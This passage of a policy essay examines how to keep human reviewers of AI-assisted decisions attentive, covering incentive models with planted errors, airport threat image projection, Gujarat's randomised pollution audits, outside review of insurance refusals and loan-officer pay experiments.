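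An agency could test whether its reviewers lack motive or ability by planting mistaken AI recommendations in their files. It could randomly assign the reviewers to four groups. One would work as usual, the second would get an hour for each file, the third would get a generous reward for each correct decision, and the fourth would get both the hour and the reward. The files would also need to include sound recommendations, so that reviewers couldn't earn the reward by rejecting everything.

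If the reward alone improved accuracy, the reviewers were capable of better work but lacked a reason to do it. If only the extra time helped, the agency should cut caseloads before it changes anyone's pay. If reviewers improved only with both, they needed the time and a reason to use it. Errors that all four groups missed would suggest that reviewers lacked skill or information, which neither money nor time could supply.

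The evidence suggests that incentives could reduce inattention a good deal. Skitka's students could see the gauges, and people paid more attention when they were held accountable for their accuracy. Similar incentives might lead a benefits reviewer to open the wage records or phone a claimant. They might also lead reviewers to learn what mistakes the system usually makes, if the reward lasts long enough to make that worthwhile.

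Incentives would do little to help a bail judge who can't tell which facts matter, a grader with 15 seconds per answer, or an admissions officer whom the committee ignores. Incentives could do harm if they encouraged the average reviewer in the benefits agency to override more often. These overseers need better information, more time or real authority, and in some cases the agency needs different overseers or none.

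The deployer controls most of those remedies, so an incentive may work better if applied to the deployer. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. If an agency couldn't use its software until its reviewers had passed such a test, it would have a reason to train them, reduce their caseloads and give them the original records. It would also have a reason to make the test easy, so someone else would need to set it.

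## Can pay keep overseers attentive as AI makes fewer mistakes?

A deployer that wants careful reviewers has to give them a reason to be careful. It usually can't see how hard they look, so it might pay them more when the final decision is right. This bonus gives them less reason to be careful as AI improves, because the final decision will nearly always be right even if the reviewer never opens the file.

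In an analysis by Wharton School professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, summarised in the school's magazine Knowledge at Wharton, the pay needed to keep people checking AI rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Even when a human and an AI together would produce the best results, a firm may sensibly delay buying better AI, rely on AI alone and accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

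A human-review mandate forbids the firm to remove the human, but the firm can keep a reviewer without paying for much reviewing.

Some evidence suggests that real people save effort in this way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants worked less hard when the AI's prediction was confident. They may have been right to, since confident predictions are often correct.

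### Paying for correct decisions

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an AI makes a mistake with probability p. The overseer chooses an amount of effort e, from 0 to 1, and c(e) measures the time and trouble this takes. If the AI makes a mistake, the overseer catches and corrects it with probability q(e). The final output is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and the overseer misses it, so it is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

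Suppose the deployer pays the overseer R for each correct output. The AI makes a mistake with probability p, and more effort raises the overseer's chance of catching it at the rate q′(e). The overseer will therefore add effort until R·p·q′(e) equals c′(e), the marginal cost of effort. If p falls, R has to rise to keep the overseer working as hard.

The simplest example has q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, which gives e = Rp. At an effort of 0.5, the overseer catches half the AI's mistakes. To get that effort, the deployer must pay 5 for each correct output if the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and 50 if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

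The overseer would receive most of this money without making any effort. At the 1 per cent error rate, an overseer who does no work earns an average of 49.50 a case, because the AI is right 99 times in 100. Making an effort of 0.5 raises that to 49.75. The extra 0.25 is enough to motivate the overseer, whose effort costs 0.125, but the deployer can't offer it without also paying the 49.50. For each mistake the overseer catches, the deployer pays 95 when the AI's error rate is 10 per cent and 9,950 when it is 1 per cent.

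Even so, the people affected may be better off with the more accurate AI. If an AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and an overseer catches half its mistakes, 5 per cent of decisions are still wrong. An AI that is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases does better than that with no checking at all. But the loss of oversight still matters for the people in that 1 per cent. If an agency refuses 100,000 claims a year, 1,000 people would be wrongly refused at that rate, and an overseer who caught half the mistakes would have helped 500 of them.

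### Why a cleverer formula doesn't solve the problem

Yin and colleagues give two lower bounds on what the deployer must pay. One is for linear pay, such as a fixed reward for each correct output. If the overseer is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average pay, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Paying only for a random sample of cases doesn't change this bound, because the AI is right in nearly all of those too.

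The other bound covers any payment rule based on which outputs were correct, including a bonus for reaching an accuracy target. Under any such rule, the expected payment must be at least μ⁻¹(C·log(1/p)). The function μ converts money into its value to the overseer, μ⁻¹ converts that value back into money, and C is a constant that depends on the minimum effort the deployer wants. For a risk-neutral overseer, the bound is C·log(1/p).

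The logarithm comes from the way effort affects accuracy. As the AI improves, the accuracy of the final outputs, x, approaches 1 and the overseer's effort can change it only slightly, so pay has to rise more steeply with each small gain. The slope must be at least C/(1 − x), and integrating it gives a logarithm. In the worked example C is 0.25, so the minimum payment is about 0.58 a case when p is 10 per cent, 1.15 when it is 1 per cent, and 3.45 when the AI errs once in a million cases. The minimum grows slowly but without limit as p falls, and the payment rules that a deployer could actually use may cost much more.

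Both results assume that the overseer knows p and the payment rule, and that each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last and catches fewer additional mistakes. The general result also assumes that pay never falls when one more output turns out to be correct.

Real overseers act on their own estimate of p. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect their effort. The students in Skitka's flying experiment thought their computer aid was wrong three times as often as it was. In the worked example, an overseer rewarded for correct outputs could triple their effort if they overestimated p by that much, at least until they noticed how rarely they found an error.

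The model also rules out negative pay, which is an important assumption. Suppose the deployer could fine the overseer 50 for each missed mistake when p is 1 per cent. The overseer would again choose an effort of 0.5 and would pay an average of 0.25 a case in fines. A base wage of 0.375 a case would cover both the fines and the effort. But one missed mistake would cost the overseer the wages from more than 130 cases, even though the AI made it. Few people would accept that job without much higher pay.

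The proof of the general bound requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every error rate. A deployer that knows p could design a rule for that rate alone. With p at 1 per cent, a bonus of about 82 for each batch of 100 cases without a mistake would also lead a risk-neutral overseer to choose an effort of 0.5. It would cost about 0.50 a case on average instead of 49.75. However, the batches would have to get longer as the AI improved. The deployer would also have to check every decision in each batch, which would mean doing the overseer's job again.

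Making inspection faster or easier is a cheaper way to get some checking, and Cachon recommends it in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. In the worked example, halving the cost of effort halves the reward the deployer has to offer, although the reward still grows as p falls.

Bastani and Cachon also favour AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1 per cent of files, but all its mistakes are in a recognisable 5 per cent, such as those with irregular income. It is wrong in 20 per cent of those files. The deployer could pay 2.50 for each correct output on those files and nothing on the rest, at an average cost of about 0.11 per file across the office. But developers are likely to fix a weakness that everyone can see, so the remaining mistakes may be unpredictable.

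### Planting mistakes for overseers to find

Yin and colleagues propose that the deployer put a wrong AI output into a small, random share of cases, which they call sentinel tasks, and pay the overseer a bonus for each one corrected. The bonuses then don't depend on the AI making mistakes of its own. Because the deployer planted the error, it already knows the right answer and doesn't have to pay anyone to work it out.

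If the deployer plants errors in a share ρ of cases and pays a bonus b for each one caught, the overseer's optimal effort e satisfies ρ·μ(b)·q′(e) = c′(e). This equation doesn't include the AI's error rate p. In the worked example with a risk-neutral overseer, e = ρb. If the deployer plants errors in 5 per cent of cases and pays 10 for each one caught, the overseer again chooses an effort of 0.5. They catch half the planted errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10, or 0.25 a case.

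| How often the AI is wrong | Reward per correct output needed for e = 0.5 | Expected cost per case | Expected cost per case with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.25 |

The last column leaves out ordinary wages and the cost of making the planted errors. It also doesn't show that the deployer gets less for its money as the AI improves. The overseer earns about 250 in bonuses per 1,000 cases, whatever the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the overseer catches about 48 real mistakes in those 1,000 cases. If it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, the overseer catches about one real mistake in every 2,000 cases and sees about 50 planted errors for each real one. Planted errors make attention affordable, but a deployer could still reasonably decide that it isn't worth the money.

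Yin and colleagues tested their scheme with simulated workers. One experiment used an American survey in which people rated messages from Joe Biden and Donald Trump after the 2020 election, and another used data on proteins. In each, an AI predicted the answers, simulated workers corrected some of them, and the researchers estimated a statistic, such as the average approval rating. They combined planted errors with a method for choosing which cases to send to a human. This reached the same precision as three other methods with about 80 per cent less money on the survey and 70 per cent less on the proteins.

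The simulated workers chose their effort by the model's own equation, so the experiments show how well the scheme works if people behave as the theory predicts, but not whether they do. The scheme still did better than the alternatives when simulated workers responded to the bonus only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the designer expected.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with people hired online to compare AI-written answers. The researchers hid test questions, called "golden questions", among the ordinary ones. These revealed the annotators' behavior better than the attention checks usually used in surveys. To work well, the golden questions needed almost certain answers and had to look like the rest. The study supports using hidden tests to measure attention, but comparing chatbot answers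 is very different from making decisions that affect whether someone can pay the rent.

### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have planted fake threats in screeners' work for more than twenty years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described a new American system called Threat Image Projection, which inserted pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent. Real bombs, like mistakes by a good AI, are so rare that a screener could ignore the screen for years without missing one.

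The best evidence on how this works comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system put a fake threat into 2.9 per cent of images. Screeners knew the system was monitoring them, and when they reported a threat, they learned at once whether it was fake. European rules require more training for screeners who score too low, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

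The researchers compared these scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of the tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had almost 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. However, the planted-threat scores overstated how well screeners detected real items, since screeners found a larger share of the planted threats.

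This suggests that planted errors can be used to measure overseers. It is weaker evidence that planted errors make people more attentive, because the study had no comparison group without them. The average score rose over the four years, but the screeners may have become more skilled, or just more familiar with the same pictures.

Linking pay to such scores also requires a lot of data. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, on a scale where 0 means the differences between people's scores are due entirely to chance. In the last six months of the study, reaching 0.8 would have taken 324 planted threats per screener, and 82 per cent of screeners had seen fewer. An overseer who reviews 1,000 files a month, 5 per cent of them with planted errors, would need more than six months to see 324, so an agency that paid monthly bonuses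 could be rewarding luck.

Planted errors may also improve overseers' ability to spot real ones. In an experiment described in Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, people watching simulated surveillance video missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and 25 per cent when threats were more frequent. Planting errors in 5 per cent of files would raise the share containing an error from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent.

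Planted errors could also replace some lost practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn from an AI's failures and lose skill when they leave the work to it. The share of cases they must handle themselves to stay competent is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast they learn from failures and γ is how fast their skill fades. If skill fades a tenth as fast as failures restore it, that share is 50 per cent when the AI fails 10 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent when it fails 1 per cent of the time. Planted errors might lower the share if overseers learn as much from them as from real failures.

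### Recognising the fakes

Some of the threats planted in airport X-ray images look unrealistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that 51 screeners rated 600 images from their airport and judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to look for such signs could score well on planted threats and still miss a real bomb.

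The flaws seem to do little damage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other screeners and estimated that removing the flaws would raise the share of missed threats only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. A bigger problem was that many fakes were easy to see. When the researchers left out the simplest bags, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points, and a terrorist would probably avoid using a simple bag.

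In Yin and colleagues' model, an overseer who can pick out the planted errors before doing any work has no incentive to check the other files. Partial recognition only weakens this incentive. In the worked example, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4 if an ordinary file seems to have a 4 per cent chance of containing a planted error instead of 5 per cent.

One suggestion is to plant real mistakes that the AI made in the past and that people corrected. These are hard to recognise as plants because the AI really made them. But the collection would contain only mistakes that somebody caught. If reviewers have always fixed wrong birth dates and let through wrong income figures, the planted errors will mostly be wrong birth dates. The agency would then be paying for the easy corrections that Lipsky's officials already preferred.

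### Keeping the test away from claimants

An airport can run these tests safely because the fake exists only on the screen. After a screener reports one, the system removes it and the screener has to examine the bag again.

A benefits office would find this harder. If it plants a wrongful refusal in a live claim and the reviewer approves it, the office must stop the refusal before it reaches the claimant. A software fault or a careless manager could let the refusal through, and even a successful test delays the claim. The office could use invented claimants instead, but a reviewer who phones one will discover the test, and phoning the claimant is often the best way to catch a real mistake. Closed cases avoid some of these problems, although the office would have to change the dates and make sure that nobody contacted the claimant again.

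The office also has to discourage reviewers from objecting to everything. In Yin and colleagues' model, effort never turns a correct output into a wrong one, but real reviewers sometimes overturn sound decisions. If the only choices are to pay or refuse, a reviewer who overturns every refusal will catch every planted wrongful refusal. With the bonus in the worked example, this reviewer would earn 0.50 a case without any effort. An honest reviewer would earn 0.25 a case, and the effort would offset half of that.

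Airports have a milder version of this problem. The scores that Buser and colleagues studied counted only the threats that screeners found, and they could not measure false alarms with their data. An agency could give reviewers some refusals it knows are correct, and withhold the bonus from anyone who overturns too many of them.

### What a bonus may do to conscience

Some reviewers check carefully because they care about claimants or take pride in their work. They may resent an employer that plants errors to test them, or start to see checking as something they do only for the bonus.

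Suppose that in the worked example, professional pride alone gives a reviewer an effort of 0.3. If the bonus leaves that pride intact, effort rises to 0.8. If the bonus destroys it, effort still rises to 0.5. But a smaller bonus of 4 that destroyed pride would reduce effort to 0.2, so the agency would get less checking than it did without a bonus. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the effect among people who oversee AI. The airport researchers expect planted threats to help motivation, because screeners otherwise get almost no feedback on their performance.

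Better AI can also weaken conscience as a motive. A reviewer who cares only about catching real mistakes has less reason to look when there are fewer of them, and in the model their effort falls in proportion to p. Pride in doing the job properly may last longer, because it doesn't depend on finding mistakes.

### Who decides what counts as an error

All these schemes reward overseers for agreeing with an answer that the deployer has chosen. Suppose a benefits agency plants errors in 5 per cent of files, and every error is an overpayment. If looking for overpayments and looking for underpayments are separate tasks, reviewers in the worked example will put an effort of 0.5 into the first and none into the second. They will earn their bonuses honestly, but a claimant whom the software has underpaid will be no better off than if they approved every file without checking it.

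This can happen without the agency intending it. Its auditors may have good records of past overpayments, which cost the agency money, but few of underpayments, because most claimants never appealed. If the agency planted mistakes taken from those records, most would be overpayments.

In other cases, the problem is the answer that the deployer counts as correct. An insurer could plant requests for treatment that its policy treats as unnecessary, and pay its doctors for refusing them. If the policy is too strict, the most attentive doctors will do the most harm. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the loan applicants recommended by the discriminatory AI repaid more than those the bankers chose. If a bank had counted choosing the applicant who repaid less as an error, it would often have penalised bankers for ignoring that AI, even when they did so to treat women or Italians fairly.

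Some questions have no answer that everyone accepts. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies people who are paid to say which of two AI-written answers they prefer, and who may legitimately disagree. The company can compare them with its experts or check whether they are consistent with themselves, and its choice determines what counts as good work. Reviewers face a similar kind of question when they decide whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment. If an agency follows the advice of Liu, Cai and colleagues to test only questions with almost certain answers, it will not test such judgements. Reviewers would then have more reason to check the arithmetic than to listen to the claimant's explanation.

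Theoretical work on these incentives usually takes the employer's point of view. Huang and colleagues, for example, define a worker's quality as the benefit the institution gets from the worker's choices. That definition suits a firm deciding whom to employ, but a legislator who requires human review to protect claimants needs one that counts a wrongful refusal as a failure even when it saves the agency money.

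An agency could move towards that definition by planting as many wrongful refusals as wrongful payments and paying staff the same bonus for catching either, or a larger one for wrongful refusals if they do more harm. But an agency that wants to cut spending has little reason to pay its staff to find people it owes money to, so someone outside the agency may need to plant the errors.

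## Does it help if someone else chooses and pays the reviewer?

An outsider who can plant errors in an agency's files could also choose and pay the people who review those files. The reviewers would then lose nothing by finding mistakes that the agency would prefer to ignore. The best evidence that this makes people more honest comes from factories in western India and doesn't involve AI.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

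In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, ordered the most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in its air and wastewater, and report to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so it barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and firms that filed false reports could lose their licence.

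These safeguards did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. An audit firm known for leniency could expect more customers, and it also saved the cost of laboratory work.

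To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

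### Four changes made together

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new rules. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not switch to a friendlier one. The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of the plant and was fixed at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy, while keeping the average fee the same. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received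 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants that had hired it directly. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors under the new rules still placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14 per cent in that range.

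Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they believe those readings were genuine.

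Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement probably explains this, because an honest report made little difference to a plant that expected no punishment. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70 per cent of the time, but it did so less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was only slightly over.

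The experiment does not clearly show how much each of the four changes contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements separately, so they introduced all three together. The fourth change, a bonus for accuracy, started a year later. At the start of that second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise it, so something else that changed that year could be responsible. There is also tentative evidence that repeat measurements mattered. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at a plant that hired them directly became more accurate at such plants.

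Duflo and colleagues expect each part of the reform to work poorly without the others. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work. Checks would be less effective if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests would still be tempted to invent the results.

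Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. India introduced national rules on environmental audits in 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random selection and a ban on auditors with financial or family ties to a project. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves to check their compliance, and that the government has left fees to later guidelines. If those guidelines let plants negotiate the price, they could bring back much of what was wrong with Gujarat's old system.

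### Patients who appeal to an outside doctor

Outside review in American health insurance is closer to AI oversight. When an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, the patient can first ask the insurer to reconsider. If it refuses again, the patient can often take the case to a second-degree overseer, a doctor who does not work for the insurer.

Most California patients who ask for outside review get the refusal reversed. According to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *2024 Annual Report*, the state resolved 3,477 such cases that year. Outside doctors overturned the refusal in 51 per cent of them and upheld it in 27 per cent. In the other 22 per cent, the insurer reversed its own refusal after the patient had asked for outside review. Most of these patients had already complained to the insurer without success, so the prospect of outside review may have led the insurer to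 look more carefully.

Private Medicare Advantage plans offer similar evidence. If a plan's insurer upholds its own refusal of advance approval, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 per cent of the standard refusals that patients or their doctors appealed in 2025. The figure was 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither of these has automatic outside review. The health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers review an appeal more carefully when they know an outsider will see it next. This is plausible, but the three types of plan also differ in their patients and in the treatments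 doctors request.

Few patients appeal at all. The table gives the latest figures for four schemes, including the one that covers injured workers in California.

| Scheme | Who decides the appeal | How many appeal | Share of refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, advance approval, 2024 | The insurer | 11.5% of refusals | 80.7%, in full or in part |
| Federal marketplace plans, bills after treatment, 2024 | The insurer | Under 1% of refusals | 34% |
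| California health plans, 2024 | Outside doctors | About 1 case per 10,000 members | 51%, plus 22% that the insurer reversed |
| California injured workers, 2025 | Outside doctors | 152,351 decisions | 10.2% |

Outside review is even rarer than the first two rows suggest. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counted about 85 million refused claims from hospitals and doctors in the insurers' own networks, and at least 5,881 appeals to an outside reviewer. Most refusals were for administrative or unspecified reasons, and many would not have qualified for outside review. If only 5 per cent did, the share of refusal reasons that concerned medical necessity, then about one in 700 of those reached an outside reviewer. Many patients don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34 per cent of people with marketplace plans believed they had a legal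 right to take a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

### Why a high overturn rate does not measure the error rate

The Medicare Advantage figures don't show that insurers wrongly refuse 80 per cent of the requests they turn down. As with the reversals cited in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, people are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, need expensive treatment or have a doctor who is willing to write letters.

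Let *s* be the share of refusals that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of the other refusals that were also wrong. The share of all refusals that were wrong is then

s·r + (1 − s)·u

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that 11.5 per cent of refusals were appealed and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded, so about 9 per cent of all refusals were overturned. Nobody knows how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 9 per cent, if all of them were correct, to 98 per cent, if none were. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some appeals succeed only when the doctor sends a document that was missing from the original request. In those cases the insurer may have been right to refuse on the evidence it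 had.

An insurer's overturn rate reveals little on its own. In 2024, patients won about 81 per cent of the disputes over medical necessity that they brought against each of two Californian insurers, Blue Shield of California and L.A. Care, a public plan that serves many people on low incomes. But Blue Shield had 5.6 outside reviews of all kinds for every 10,000 members, and L.A. Care had only 0.2. L.A. Care may have wrongly refused far fewer people, or its members may have been less able to appeal or may have used another route, and the overturn rate doesn't show which.

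The selection of cases for review can also make an insurer look better than it is. For injured workers, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026) gives an overturn rate of only 10.2 per cent. That doesn't prove that insurers treat injured workers more fairly than other patients. CWCI's *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes*, from an industry research institute, links these disputes partly to a few high-volume providers. If some medical practices contest nearly every refusal, outside doctors will see many weak cases as well as strong ones. The two schemes also differ in their medical guidelines and the treatments in dispute.

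A legislator who ignores which patients seek a review could reward the wrong insurer. A bill in the California Legislature (2025) proposed to fine insurers that lost more than half of their outside reviews in any one category of care, counting cases the insurer conceded as losses. An insurer that wrongly refused thousands of patients could avoid the fine if most of them gave up and those who persisted had weak cases, while a more careful insurer could be fined for losing six reviews out of ten.

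Gujarat's regulator avoided this problem because the engineers chose at random which readings to repeat. An agency that uses AI could do the same by sending an outside reviewer a random sample of its refusals, including those nobody had challenged. If 5 per cent of refusals were wrong, a sample of 2,000 would usually give an estimate within about one percentage point of the true rate. The agency should also include approvals in the sample, because claimants don't appeal when it pays them too much.

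### When the bank keeps its reviewers but changes their pay

Hiring outsiders is expensive, and a deployer might get similar results by paying its own reviewers differently. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2013) tested this with experienced commercial bank loan officers deciding on small-business loans in an emerging economy. Their job resembles that of an overseer at a bank, who also assesses strangers from a file.

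Cole and colleagues compared three ways of paying loan officers. The first rewarded officers for each loan they approved, whether or not the borrower repaid. The second gave a modest reward for an approved loan only if the borrower repaid. The third gave a large reward for good loans and penalised officers when a borrower defaulted. Officers on the third scheme put more effort into examining applications and made more profitable decisions.

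Pay also changed how the officers saw the risk. Those on permissive pay rated loans as significantly less risky than officers who examined the same loans under performance pay. They may have been sincere, because a person who gains from approving something can easily come to believe it should be approved. Training and long experience did not prevent this. Optimistic and cautious officers responded to the money in much the same way, so a bank could not solve the problem just by hiring a different type of person.

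According to Cole and colleagues, incentives had less effect on officers when the bank delayed the payment or when there was a limit to what a bad loan could cost them personally. Both conditions are common in real pay contracts and would be hard to avoid in AI oversight. An agency may have to wait months for an appeal to show whether a reviewer was right, and few reviewers would accept a contract that let the agency take back their wages.

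The experiment shows that internal reviewers can become more careful without changing employers. But it rewarded them for protecting the bank's money. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it loses some profit, but the borrower may lose a business, and the officers' pay took no account of the borrower's loss. The bank also never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. To protect applicants, a bank would have to pay its officers for avoiding wrongful refusals, which it can't easily observe and has little reason to value. An insurer that saves money on refusals has even less reason to pay its reviewers for avoiding them.

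### What can be checked a second time

A pollution reading is unusually easy to check. Gujarat's engineers used the same technology as the auditors and sampled the same places. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch didn't prove that an auditor had lied, but the researchers averaged the differences across many readings before setting anyone's pay.

Parts of an AI overseer's job are similar. If software has misread a payslip, an outside reviewer can see the mistake by looking at the payslip. Medical necessity is harder to judge, although doctors can consult guidelines. It's harder still to decide whether someone's depression prevents them from working, or whether a father who spent a month caring for a sick child had a good excuse for not looking for a job.

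Suppose careful reviewers who read the same disability file agree only 70 per cent of the time. A reviewer who matches the outside checker that often may be doing the job as well as anyone could. If the agency pays extra for each match, reviewers will learn to predict the checker's opinion instead of forming their own. The agency could use three checkers and test reviewers only on files where all three agreed, or it could plant errors in files, but neither method would show how reviewers handle difficult files.

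Unfairness may not be visible in a single file. A refused loan can look reasonable on its own, even if the bank refuses women more often than men with the same finances. An outsider would have to compare many decisions to notice this, which is a job for a statistician with access to the bank's records. A reviewer who receives one file at a time can't make that comparison, however independent they are.

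Outside reviewers may also know less than staff do. Allegheny County's screeners, for example, had the county's own records. California requires insurers to give outside doctors the medical records and other material behind a refusal, but a doctor can't correct a mistake if the fact that reveals it was never in the file. Gujarat's auditors could visit the plant, and someone who reviews benefit claims would similarly need the right to telephone the claimant.

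### Cost, delay and repeat business

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that Gujarat's new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from the value of cleaner air and water to people nearby. The calculation is different for an agency that refuses 100,000 claims a year. If a proper outside review takes half an hour and costs £20, reviewing every refusal would cost £2 million. Reviewing a random 2 per cent would cost £40,000, but it would directly help only the claimants in the sample. The others would benefit only if the results made the agency more careful.

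Gujarat also shows the danger of setting the fee too low. If the agency paid £3 per file instead of £20, the same reviewer would have less than five minutes for each. To make a living, reviewers would have to approve most of the software's recommendations without reading them, even though the agency had no part in choosing the reviewers.

Outside review also takes time. Insurers typically decide on a request for advance approval in about a day, according to KFF. Patients in California usually have to give the insurer 30 days to answer a complaint before they can turn to the state, unless the case is urgent. The outside doctors who judge injured workers' cases take an average of six or seven days after all the records have arrived. Such a wait may be tolerable for a patient disputing the bill for a past treatment, but it is much worse for someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent. An agency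 could pay such claimants during the review, though it might not be able to recover the money from those who lose.

A reviewer who is independent of the deployer can still depend on someone else. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two credit-rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Outside reviewers can face the same pressure from whoever renews their contract. California's regulator, the Department of Managed Health Care, runs the review programme for health plans. Its *Introduction of a New Independent Medical Review Organization* (2025) records that when the department brought in another review organisation, it sent insurers the organisation's price list. This arrangement can make insurers pay for reviews without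 letting them choose the doctor. The reviewers then have a reason to satisfy the department, but this protects patients only as long as the department wants accurate decisions.

The regulator must also be willing to act on what reviewers find. When outside doctors overturn a refusal in California, the insurer must provide the treatment, and in 2024 the state fined Anthem Blue Cross $690,000 for paying too slowly after such decisions. India's state pollution boards are in a weaker position, with nearly half of their technical and other posts vacant in 2025. A former head of one board told Mongabay-India that auditors' findings would achieve little unless the authorities acted on them.

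A welfare ministry that uses AI poses a harder problem than an insurer, because the state would be hiring outsiders to judge its own software. If a single company holds the review contract, it may worry that ministers who want to cut spending will replace it for overturning too many refusals. Assigning cases at random among several companies would reduce this pressure, but only if the ministry could not drop a company for finding too many mistakes.

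## Which legal protections and institutions could tie overseers to the people affected?

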